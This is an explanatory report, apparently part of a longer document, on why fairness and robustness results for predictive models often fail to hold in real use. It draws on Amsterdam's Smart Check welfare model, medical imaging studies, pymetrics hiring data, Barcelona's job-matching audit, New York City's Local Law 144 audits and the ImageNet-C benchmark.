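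In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports found that most of the original model's gaps had reversed. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also flagged more people than the city intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city ended the project in November 2023 and went back to caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

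Chance could account for part of the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. Even if the model's true error rate were the same for both groups, a gap at least that large would appear in about 8% of pilots of this size.

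The city's results were also hard to reproduce. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so outside journalists sent it their code, and officials ran the tests and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the corrected model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they supported the same conclusions.

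The city lists Smart Check as out of use in *Researchworthiness*, its Algorithm Register entry on a Dutch government website. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim, based on the test result, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but it doesn't mention what happened in the pilot.

### When base rates change

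Simple arithmetic would predict some of Smart Check's problems in the pilot. As in the lender's example, a group's selection rate depends on its base rate, p, and on the model's true and false positive rates.

Suppose a model flags 85% of the applications that need investigating and 15% of the sound ones. On test data where half of the applications need investigating, it flags 50% of applicants, and 15% of the flags are wrong. If only 7% of live applications need investigating, the same model with the same threshold flags 20% of applicants:

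0.85 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.93 = 0.0595 + 0.1395 = 0.199

Wrong flags make up 0.1395 of that 0.199, or 70%, so investigators would now find nothing wrong in most of the cases they open, although the model's true and false positive rates haven't changed. The false positive share, Amsterdam's chosen metric, nearly doubles from 7.5% to 14%. The 7% only roughly approximates Amsterdam's real base rate, because it is the share that caseworkers flagged.

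Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what happens to fairness metrics when the base rate changes by a different amount in each group. They assume that, within each group, people with a given true outcome have the same mix of features as before. For example, a disease may become more common among women without its symptoms changing. Under this assumption, each group's true and false positive rates stay the same, so a model that satisfies equalized odds in testing will still satisfy it in use.

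Demographic parity has no such protection. A model that approves both groups equally often will keep doing so after a change in base rates only if

change in p of A × (TPR − FPR in A) = change in p of B × (TPR − FPR in B)

For the lender's model in the earlier example, TPR − FPR is 0.70 in both groups, so both base rates would have to move by the same number of percentage points. The false discovery rate also changes with the base rate, but nonlinearly, so a small change in a low base rate can change it a lot.

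In simulated data, Asiaee and Aryan found that the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 however much they changed the base rates, while the demographic parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. They designed these shifts to satisfy their assumption, so the experiment confirms the formulas but doesn't show how often real shifts take this form.

They also propose a way to restore demographic parity without waiting for outcomes:

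1. Estimate each group's new base rate from the scores of recent applicants.
2. Adjust every score to match the new base rate.
3. Choose a threshold for each group so that all groups have the same selection rate.

On a version of the Adult census data with altered base rates, this method reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. But the organization must know each person's group and be willing to use different thresholds for different groups. The method can also worsen another metric. In one simulation, it raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

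### Why base rates alone do not explain Amsterdam's reversal

A fall in base rates would explain why Smart Check flagged too many people, but it would have moved the gap by nationality in the opposite direction from the change observed.

The corrected model had nearly equal false positive shares in testing. If the base rates in that test were close to 47% and 60%, equal shares would mean a higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants, such as the 34% against 26% calculated above. If only 7% of applications in each group needed investigating during the pilot, multiplying those rates by 0.93 would give false positive shares of 32% for non-Dutch applicants and 24% for Dutch applicants. The model would again have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

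With those error rates, a change in base rates could produce the reversal only if the two groups' rates moved very far apart. If 7% of Dutch applications needed investigating, the figure for non-Dutch applications would have to be more than 29%. Nothing in the published accounts suggests such a difference, so the model's error rates within the groups probably changed as well.

Lighthouse Reports considers the deterioration hard to explain. The threshold was probably too low for live applications, and raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but a low threshold doesn't explain why the gap changed direction. The change in population may have contributed, because the pilot included everyone who applied, whereas the training data included only people the city had already chosen to investigate. Applicants' circumstances may also have changed since 2022, and investigators may have judged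 applications differently when their decisions had real consequences. The published totals are not enough to determine which of these factors contributed.

### When the inputs change

Another kind of change, called covariate shift, happens when a model is used on a new mix of people, but people with the same recorded characteristics still have the same chance of the outcome. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) warns that methods that ignore this shift can satisfy a fairness definition on training data and severely violate it on test data.

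A model that satisfies equalized odds can stop satisfying it under covariate shift, when the mix of applicants changes but the relationship between their features and repayment does not. Suppose the lender's model gives each applicant in group B either a 30% or an 80% chance of repaying, and both scores are accurate. The lender approves everyone who scores 80%. At first, half of group B's applicants have the higher score. After the lender opens a branch in a richer district, four-fifths do. The approval rate rises from 73% to 91% among group B applicants who would repay, and from 22% to 53% among those who would default. If group A's rates matched group B's before the change and stay the same, the model no longer satisfies equalized odds.

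| Quantity for group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who would repay) | 55% | 70% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 73% | 91% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 53% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |

If group A stays the same, the lender's equalized odds difference can change by more than 0.3, even though the model is exactly as accurate about each individual as before. The model also stays calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, so 80% of people who score 80% still repay. If the model gave more than two scores, the share of approved applicants who repay could change too, because the mix of scores above the threshold could change.

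The base rate rose in this example too, so a team that sees a new base rate needs to know why it changed before it can tell which metrics to stop trusting.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) offers a way to anticipate which metrics will change when a medical model moves to a new setting. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms that the model uses. A heart clinic sees more heart attacks than a family doctor does, but if a heart attack produces the same symptoms in both places, true and false positive rates should carry over and calibration should not. In prognosis, a patient's present characteristics help cause a later outcome. A specialist hospital sees older and sicker patients, but if patients with the same characteristics face the same risk wherever they are treated, calibration should carry over and true and false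 positive rates should not.

Van Amsterdam tested this by comparing 1,170 later validations of heart disease models, taken from a published review, with the original results. As expected, how well the models separated patients who had the outcome from those who didn't varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, so the evidence that those are more stable is weak.

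The rule also applies to fairness metrics if it holds within each group:

| What changes | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Base rates, while people with the same outcome still look the same to the model | Can change | Stays the same | Can change |
| Inputs, while people with the same inputs still have the same chance of the outcome | Can change | Can change | Stays the same if the model was well calibrated |
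| Several of these at once | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Many models use both causes and effects of the outcome they predict. A model for detecting a disease might use age, which affects the risk of getting it, and fever, which the disease causes. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers use only causes or only effects as inputs where possible, because neither calibration nor error rates are sure to stay the same when a model mixes them. Van Amsterdam adds that if calibration and error rates both stay the same at a new site, the site was probably too similar to the old one to be much of a test.

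### Two medical models that met several changes at once

Real changes often belong in the last row of the table. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) examines two models whose fairness results did not carry over, to find out what had changed.

A model that is about equally accurate for all age groups in one place may not be in another. Researchers trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs and patient information, using 12,024 cases from a service covering 17 sites in two US states. They then tested it on other cases from the same service and on 1,843 cases from Colombia, counting an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. Across ten trained copies of the model, the largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 1 percentage point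 on the US cases and 13 points on the Colombian ones.

The other model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on patients from general units and tested it on patients from cardiac units in the same Boston hospital system. The accuracy gap between men and women rose from 1 point to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other ages in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. Comparing only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

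To find the cause, Schrouff and colleagues used conditional independence tests, which check whether something differs between two places after accounting for the things that influence it. For the skin model, the procedure works like this:

1. The researchers draw a diagram of what causes what. Age and sex affect which conditions people have, and all of these affect what the photographs look like.
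2. They compare age and sex in the two places directly, because nothing else in the diagram influences them.
3. They reweight the cases so that age and sex match in the two places, then compare how common each condition is. Any remaining difference can't come from age or sex.
4. They reweight again so that the conditions match too, then compare the photographs.

The researchers found a difference at every step. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 for the US patients. Three of the 27 condition categories still differed in frequency after adjustment for age and sex. The photographs also differed for comparable patients with the same condition. In one group of older women, the typical US case had three images and the typical Colombian case had five. In intensive care, the two sets of patients differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. None of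 the metrics the researchers examined was guaranteed to hold under changes like these.

Before the move, they then adjusted the intensive care model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This correction reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it increased the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap there rose to 11.4 points. As in Amsterdam, a correction that worked on the developers' data left some people worse off elsewhere.

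A team can use these tests to find which assumptions have failed, but not to certify that a model is safe to move. With few cases from the new site, a test can easily miss a real difference. It also can't detect changes in anything the site didn't record, and its result depends on whether the diagram is right. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data from the intended site early, when developers can still change the model or choose a different task.

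### Medical imaging at new hospitals

Two models are too few to show how often transfer fails. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using several methods for reducing unfairness, and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. For each finding, such as an enlarged heart, they measured the kind of error that could delay treatment and compared it across age, sex, race, and combinations of sex and race.

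Models that performed well overall in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For 16 combinations of finding and demographic attribute, the researchers checked whether the models with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, compared by age, they almost always did, with a correlation of 0.98. But in five combinations the correlation was negative, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair at the other hospitals. In three more it was positive but weak.

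In another test, Yang and colleagues moved a model from a California hospital to the Boston one. Its task was to identify X-rays with nothing wrong, so a false positive meant calling a sick patient healthy. In California, the false positive rates for men and women were almost identical. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of about 3 points. A team with results for each group in both places can do this calculation to see which patients to collect more data on.

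The study also suggests how to choose a model when data from the new hospital isn't available: pick the one whose internal calculations are least useful for predicting a patient's age, sex or race. On average across 42 comparisons, models chosen this way had smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gap in testing. This may be because a model can use demographic traits as a shortcut, which stops working when the link between those traits and disease changes.

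Later work suggests that this may not be a general rule. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that removing demographic information can create bias. If a disease is more common in one group, the signs of disease are also clues to group membership. A model whose internal numbers look the same for both groups must flag both groups equally often, so it makes more errors in at least one of them.

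They tested this on tabular and X-ray data with a method that they found removes the information more thoroughly than most. On Adult, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40. When they instead removed only the differences between people with the same true outcome, the equalized odds gap fell to 0.08. A change in base rates also doesn't undo this second version. But on a dataset about crime in US communities, the second version increased the equalized odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

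The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Yang and colleagues moved models between hospitals, while Parikh and colleagues changed how common the outcomes were within each dataset. Parikh and colleagues also found that most popular methods fail to remove much demographic information, and they suspect that earlier studies saw benefits because the removal was incomplete. Their results therefore cast doubt on why the models in the earlier study transferred better, but not on whether they did. When choosing among similar models, a developer could reasonably prefer one that reveals less about demographics, but shouldn't try to remove that information completely.

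Fairness results, including disparities, sometimes transfer to new places. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* describes a model that looks for poor heart function in chest scans. Its results followed a similar pattern at a second hospital, where it performed best among men and people aged 65 and over. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a general-purpose chest X-ray model missed disease more often in women, younger people and Black patients, and underdiagnosed consistently across five datasets from different countries. Retraining on local data may not be enough to remove disparities. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, researchers retrained a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. It became more accurate overall, but disparities remained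 for Hispanic patients and several other groups.

A hospital therefore can't assume that a gap will grow, shrink or stay the same when it adopts a model from elsewhere. It has to measure the gap on its own patients.

### Does a correction that worked on one dataset work on another?

Teams often choose a fairness correction because it worked in a published study, so the correction, like the model, has to work in the new setting. Narla applied one correction tool, ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations covering areas such as criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. The study shows how much the tool's effect depends on where a team uses it, but not what happens when a corrected model moves, because each evaluation fitted and tested the correction on a single dataset.

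Of the 21 pairs of model and dataset, 14 had a demographic parity difference above 0.2 before the correction, and the tool reduced it in nine of them. Four pairs started below 0.05, and the tool increased the difference in three. The remaining three pairs, all from a healthcare survey, started between those values, and the tool reduced the difference in two.

The five failures among the high-disparity pairs were measurement problems. Four came from the COMPAS and national census data, where the metric depended on tiny groups. The census test set had 20,000 people, but its two smallest racial categories had only 5 and 25. With every group included, the tool appeared to increase one census model's gap from 0.302 to 0.373. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, all four failures became improvements, and that model's gap fell from 0.302 to 0.078.

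The fifth failure involved a random forest that predicted students' grades. Narla had chosen the thresholds using the same records that trained the model. A random forest can almost memorize its training data, and this one classified every training record correctly, so its scores on those records were a poor guide to how it would score new students. With these thresholds, the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla instead set aside a quarter of the training records and chose the thresholds on those, the gap fell to 0.007. The same change turned a failure in the healthcare data into an improvement.

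For the other two types of model, setting records aside made the improvement smaller in all four cases Narla checked, perhaps because it left fewer records for training. Whether to set records aside matters most for models that fit their training data very closely.

The main pattern is plausible because a tool has more room to help when the gap is large, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the counts. Five of the 14 high-disparity pairs use the same law school data. If that dataset counts only once, the tool helped in 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 pairs before the measurement checks, depending on which version of the data preparation is kept.

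The evidence of harm is weaker still. The four low-disparity pairs come from two lending datasets, and one of the three increases was only from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two came from loans to agricultural businesses, where the groups were types of company rather than people. The larger of these was from 0.009 to 0.031, still well below the 0.1 convention. These results support measuring the gap before correcting it, but they are too few to establish 0.05 as a level below which correction does harm.

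## Can a deployed system pass a fairness test and still disadvantage a group?

Between December 2018 and December 2022, the hiring technology company pymetrics used online games to screen job applicants for 156 employers. Among applicants who reported their race, its models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's cutoff of 0.8. The models always give the same score to the same game results, so anyone with the data could reproduce this ratio. But when outside researchers calculated the ratio for each job separately, about one in ten of the jobs they tested failed the rule for Black applicants.

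### Pooling different jobs

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions. Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model then gave each application a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations. They consider it very likely that employers rejected everyone else.

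Researchers at pymetrics had already published an analysis of the pooled applications, and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled the data. They then tested each position separately, because the guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They included positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and counted a position as showing adverse impact if it met three conditions:

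1. The group's impact ratio was below 0.8.
2. The gap was statistically significant, meaning that the difference in selection rates was at least 1.96 times its standard error.
3. The gap remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a stricter standard that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5% or less.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
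|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

The 10.6% figure for Black applicants represents 82 positions, of which about four might be false alarms. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed the screening.

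About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, because they could not count affected people who had not reported their race and had to leave out positions where too few applicants had reported it. But within a tested position, including the applicants with no recorded race could raise or lower the ratio.

The company had also tried to remove adverse impact from each model during development. Outside researchers, whose study it funded, confirmed that the seven models they inspected had been trained under a constraint meant to do this. Some of the gaps in live use therefore probably arose because fairness achieved in development did not carry over to deployment, as in Amsterdam and the hospitals.

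Pooling can hide a gap even when a group does worse in every job. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst | 320 of 800 (40%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 536 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.00 |

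Group B fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs but has the higher selection rate overall, because most of its members applied for the job that is easier to get. A pooled rate is an average of the rates in each job, weighted by where the group's members applied:

pooled rate for B = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 28% = 53.6%

Pooling results across jobs can also make a fair tool look unfair. If the tool selected 80% of warehouse applicants and 40% of analyst applicants in both groups, the pooled rates would be 48% for group A and 72% for group B. Group A would then have an impact ratio of 0.67, although the tool selected both groups at the same rate in each job.

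Pooling applicants across positions helps because a single position may attract too few applicants from some groups to give a reliable ratio. If a position has 30 Black applicants and 300 White applicants, and 58% of the White applicants are selected, the Black selection rate has to fall to about 39% before the gap is statistically significant. That is a ratio of 0.68, so a significance test would often miss a real ratio of 0.75.

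An analyst can keep much of the benefit of a large sample by calculating the gap within each job and averaging the gaps. In the invented example, gaps of 20 and 12 percentage points average to 16. But gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in this average too. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The analyst therefore needs to report the results for each job alongside the average.

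Grouping similar jobs was not enough to reveal the problem at pymetrics. When the researchers grouped positions by type of occupation, the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65.

Testing each position separately still doesn't show what happens to a person who applies for several. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, more than expected if the decisions were independent. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant it rejected at one company had no chance at another that used it. A group could have the same selection rate as every other group in each job and still include more people who are rejected for every job they apply for.

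### Predicting the wrong thing

A fairness test can compare the right groups at the right level and still check the model against the wrong outcome. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) explains that the algorithm predicted patients' future health care costs instead of their medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

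Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A, but $700 on patients in group B, who have more trouble getting appointments. A model predicts these costs perfectly, and patients qualify for extra care if their predicted cost is at least $7,000. A patient in A qualifies with seven conditions, while a patient in B needs ten. An evaluator who uses actual cost as the true outcome will find no errors in either group, so the equalized odds difference is 0.

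Metrics such as equalized odds are calculated as if the recorded outcome were correct, so they can't reveal a fault in it. The impact ratio doesn't use outcomes, but it can miss the same problem. If 20% of group A and 40% of group B need extra care, and the program accepts the sickest 20% of each group, the ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though the program accepts everyone in A who needs care and only half of those in B who do.

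Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach described this kind of mistake in 2021 with ideas from measurement theory in the social sciences. Medical need, creditworthiness and job performance are constructs, meaning things that people care about but can't observe directly. Developers have to infer them from things they can observe, and the inference rests on assumptions that may be wrong. Some of the checks that social scientists use to test a measure's validity show what is wrong with cost as a measure of need:

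- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole construct? Cost leaves out illnesses that nobody treated.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of the same construct? In the example, a count of chronic conditions would rank the patients differently.
- Discriminant validity: does it also pick up something else? Cost partly measures access to care.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on it? Patients who already receive too little care are less likely to be offered more.

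Hiring tools also raise questions of validity. To train a model for a client, pymetrics compared the game results of at least 50 people already in the job with those of people chosen at random from its database. The model therefore learned who resembled the current staff, which may not be the same as who would do the job well. Bommasani and colleagues did not assess whether the games predict performance. Without that information, a US court or agency can still treat adverse impact as a reason to investigate, but an employer can't tell whether the tool works or whether a fairer one would work equally well.

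### Testing the tool or the whole process

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with vacancies. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
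2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns a list of matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and makes a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by salary and working hours:

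| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in full-time and better-paid jobs. The agency also matched them to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average, and the gap persisted in 15 of 20 sectors. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Older people may not have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

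The salary results probably describe only part of the process. Analysts shortlisted 11.9% of men overall, a higher rate than for men in any of the three salary bands, so many records must fall outside the bands. The hiring figures are also incomplete because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

A test of TalentClue alone could not detect an employer's unnecessary requirement, an analyst's choice of keywords or an older person's absence from the database. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of whether they did. TalentClue's vendor did not reveal how the platform ranks people, and Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates. Galdón-Clavell also had no data on candidates' qualifications, which might explain some of the gaps.

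Small gaps at several stages can also add up to a large one. If a group has an impact ratio of 0.9 at each of three successive stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

Later stages can also reduce a gap. In Barcelona, age groups differed less in hiring than in shortlisting. An evaluator therefore needs results for each stage as well as the final result, which can be acceptable even when an earlier stage treats people unequally.

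### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, is a prominent test of whether a mandated fairness metric can protect job applicants. The law covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, or that replaces their judgment. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

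If the tool selects people, *The Rules of the City of New York* require the auditor to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor must state how many people had an unknown sex or race, and may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer then publishes a summary.

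The city permits the kind of pooling that hid the gaps at pymetrics. In the city's worked example, an auditor merges applicants from several employers. *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a 2023 guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), adds that the data need not come from the same type of position. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. A first-time user could publish a ratio calculated entirely from other companies' applicants.

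The worked example also includes a group of only 17 Native American women. Their impact ratio was 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could leave this group out under the 2% rule.

For scoring tools, the median may be far from the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose 100 people from each of groups A and B apply, and half of each group scores above the median, for a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them belong to group A, the impact ratio for group B in interviews is 0.25. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticized both this median-based measure and an earlier proposal to compare average scores, because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores.

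The rules also leave open how much of the process an audit should cover. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor could test the tool alone, the entire decision process or some part of it. Galdón-Clavell argues that the kind of audit the law requires would have found Barcelona's system non-discriminatory. That is plausible for the overall hiring figures, but the law might not apply to such a system, because the DCWP guide exempts tools that search a bank of résumés for people who have not applied for a specific position.

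A yearly audit can also become outdated before the next one. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. Shortlisting rates roughly halved over the same period, which would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points if the ratio between the rates had stayed the same. Something else must have changed too, but what changed cannot be determined from the data.

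### What employers published

The law sets no minimum impact ratio and, according to the DCWP guide, does not require employers to take any specific action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on what employers publish and whether anyone checks it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for published audits for more than a year and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. For 62% of the audits, they could not tell which jobs the tool was used for, so a reader could not check for the pooling problem. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores could not be used to assess the tool.

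Sex or race was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each impact ratio could go if everyone with missing information belonged to the group in question. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing information had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

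Published summaries of these audits can sound contradictory. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which they also describe, collected 13 reports with 386 ratios and found that 96% were above 0.8. Both can be true, because each report contains many ratios. If a report has 30 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is

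1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 71%

A headline that 96% of ratios pass and a headline that most audits contain a failure could therefore describe the same reports.

The small number of audits doesn't prove that most employers broke the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Employers with poor results also have a reason to decide that they are exempt, so the published ratios may look better than the unpublished ones.

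The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the Comptroller's staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department.

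The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Another law firm's client alert, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities.

### Is a simple ratio worth requiring?

Some critics object to the impact ratio itself. One commenter in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* argues that bias can't be reduced to this ratio and that an audit must consider whether the scores are valid. A lottery among the applicants, for example, would have a ratio close to 1 in any large sample. Barach (2026) notes in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* that the ratio also can't help rejected applicants learn whether their own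 rejection was unfair.

A mandated audit also creates a practical danger, because vendors can cite it as evidence that their systems are unbiased. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening was free from "any biases", although the public version of the audit did not appear to report how many applicants were in each group.

But a simple ratio has advantages. An employer can calculate it without waiting to learn who would have performed well. A fixed formula also gives companies less room to choose whichever metric makes them look best. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, which is how Gerchick and colleagues noticed selection rates that didn't match the published counts. Galdón-Clavell compared ratios within salary bands and other categories instead of using a more complex statistical model, partly because people without technical training could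 follow the results.

The ratio was also enough to reveal the gaps in both Barcelona and the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues used the same 0.8 cutoff as the company's own researchers but reached a different conclusion because they applied it to each position. They recommend that regulators and auditors do the same. New York could require this without a new metric, and could also require auditors to use the employer's actual cutoff score instead of the median. Employers would have to publish more numbers, many based on few applicants, so each ratio would need to include its group sizes and a confidence interval.

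Even with these changes, an employer would need separate evidence of whether a tool predicts the right thing, such as a comparison of applicants' scores with their later job performance. That comparison would cover only the people the employer hired, and supervisors' ratings of them could also be biased.

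## Do robustness scores predict how a model performs in use?

Before 2019, researchers who tested image models on noisy or blurred pictures often made the pictures themselves, so they could pick the kinds of damage their model handled best. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gave them a shared test. Other researchers then checked whether models that did well on such tests also did well on new photographs.

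### Scores on artificially damaged images

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They used software to apply 15 kinds of damage to the test images, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They discourage researchers from training models on these kinds of damage, because the test is meant to show how a model handles damage it hasn't seen before.

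Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each model with AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = model's errors at all five severities / AlexNet's errors at all five severities

The mean corruption error is a model's error rate relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 kinds of damage and written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7, which means it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images, not that it gets 76.7% of them wrong.

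A model can earn a good score just by being accurate to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which divides the model's increase in errors by AlexNet's increase. In this invented example, the two measures favor different models:

| | Errors on clean images | Errors in fog | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 80% | 100 | 100 |
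| Model 1 | 35% | 65% | 81 | 75 |
| Model 2 | 20% | 60% | 75 | 100 |

Model 2 makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog reduces model 1's accuracy less. On the real benchmark, relative robustness barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNet models. The newer networks did better on damaged images mainly because they did better on all images.

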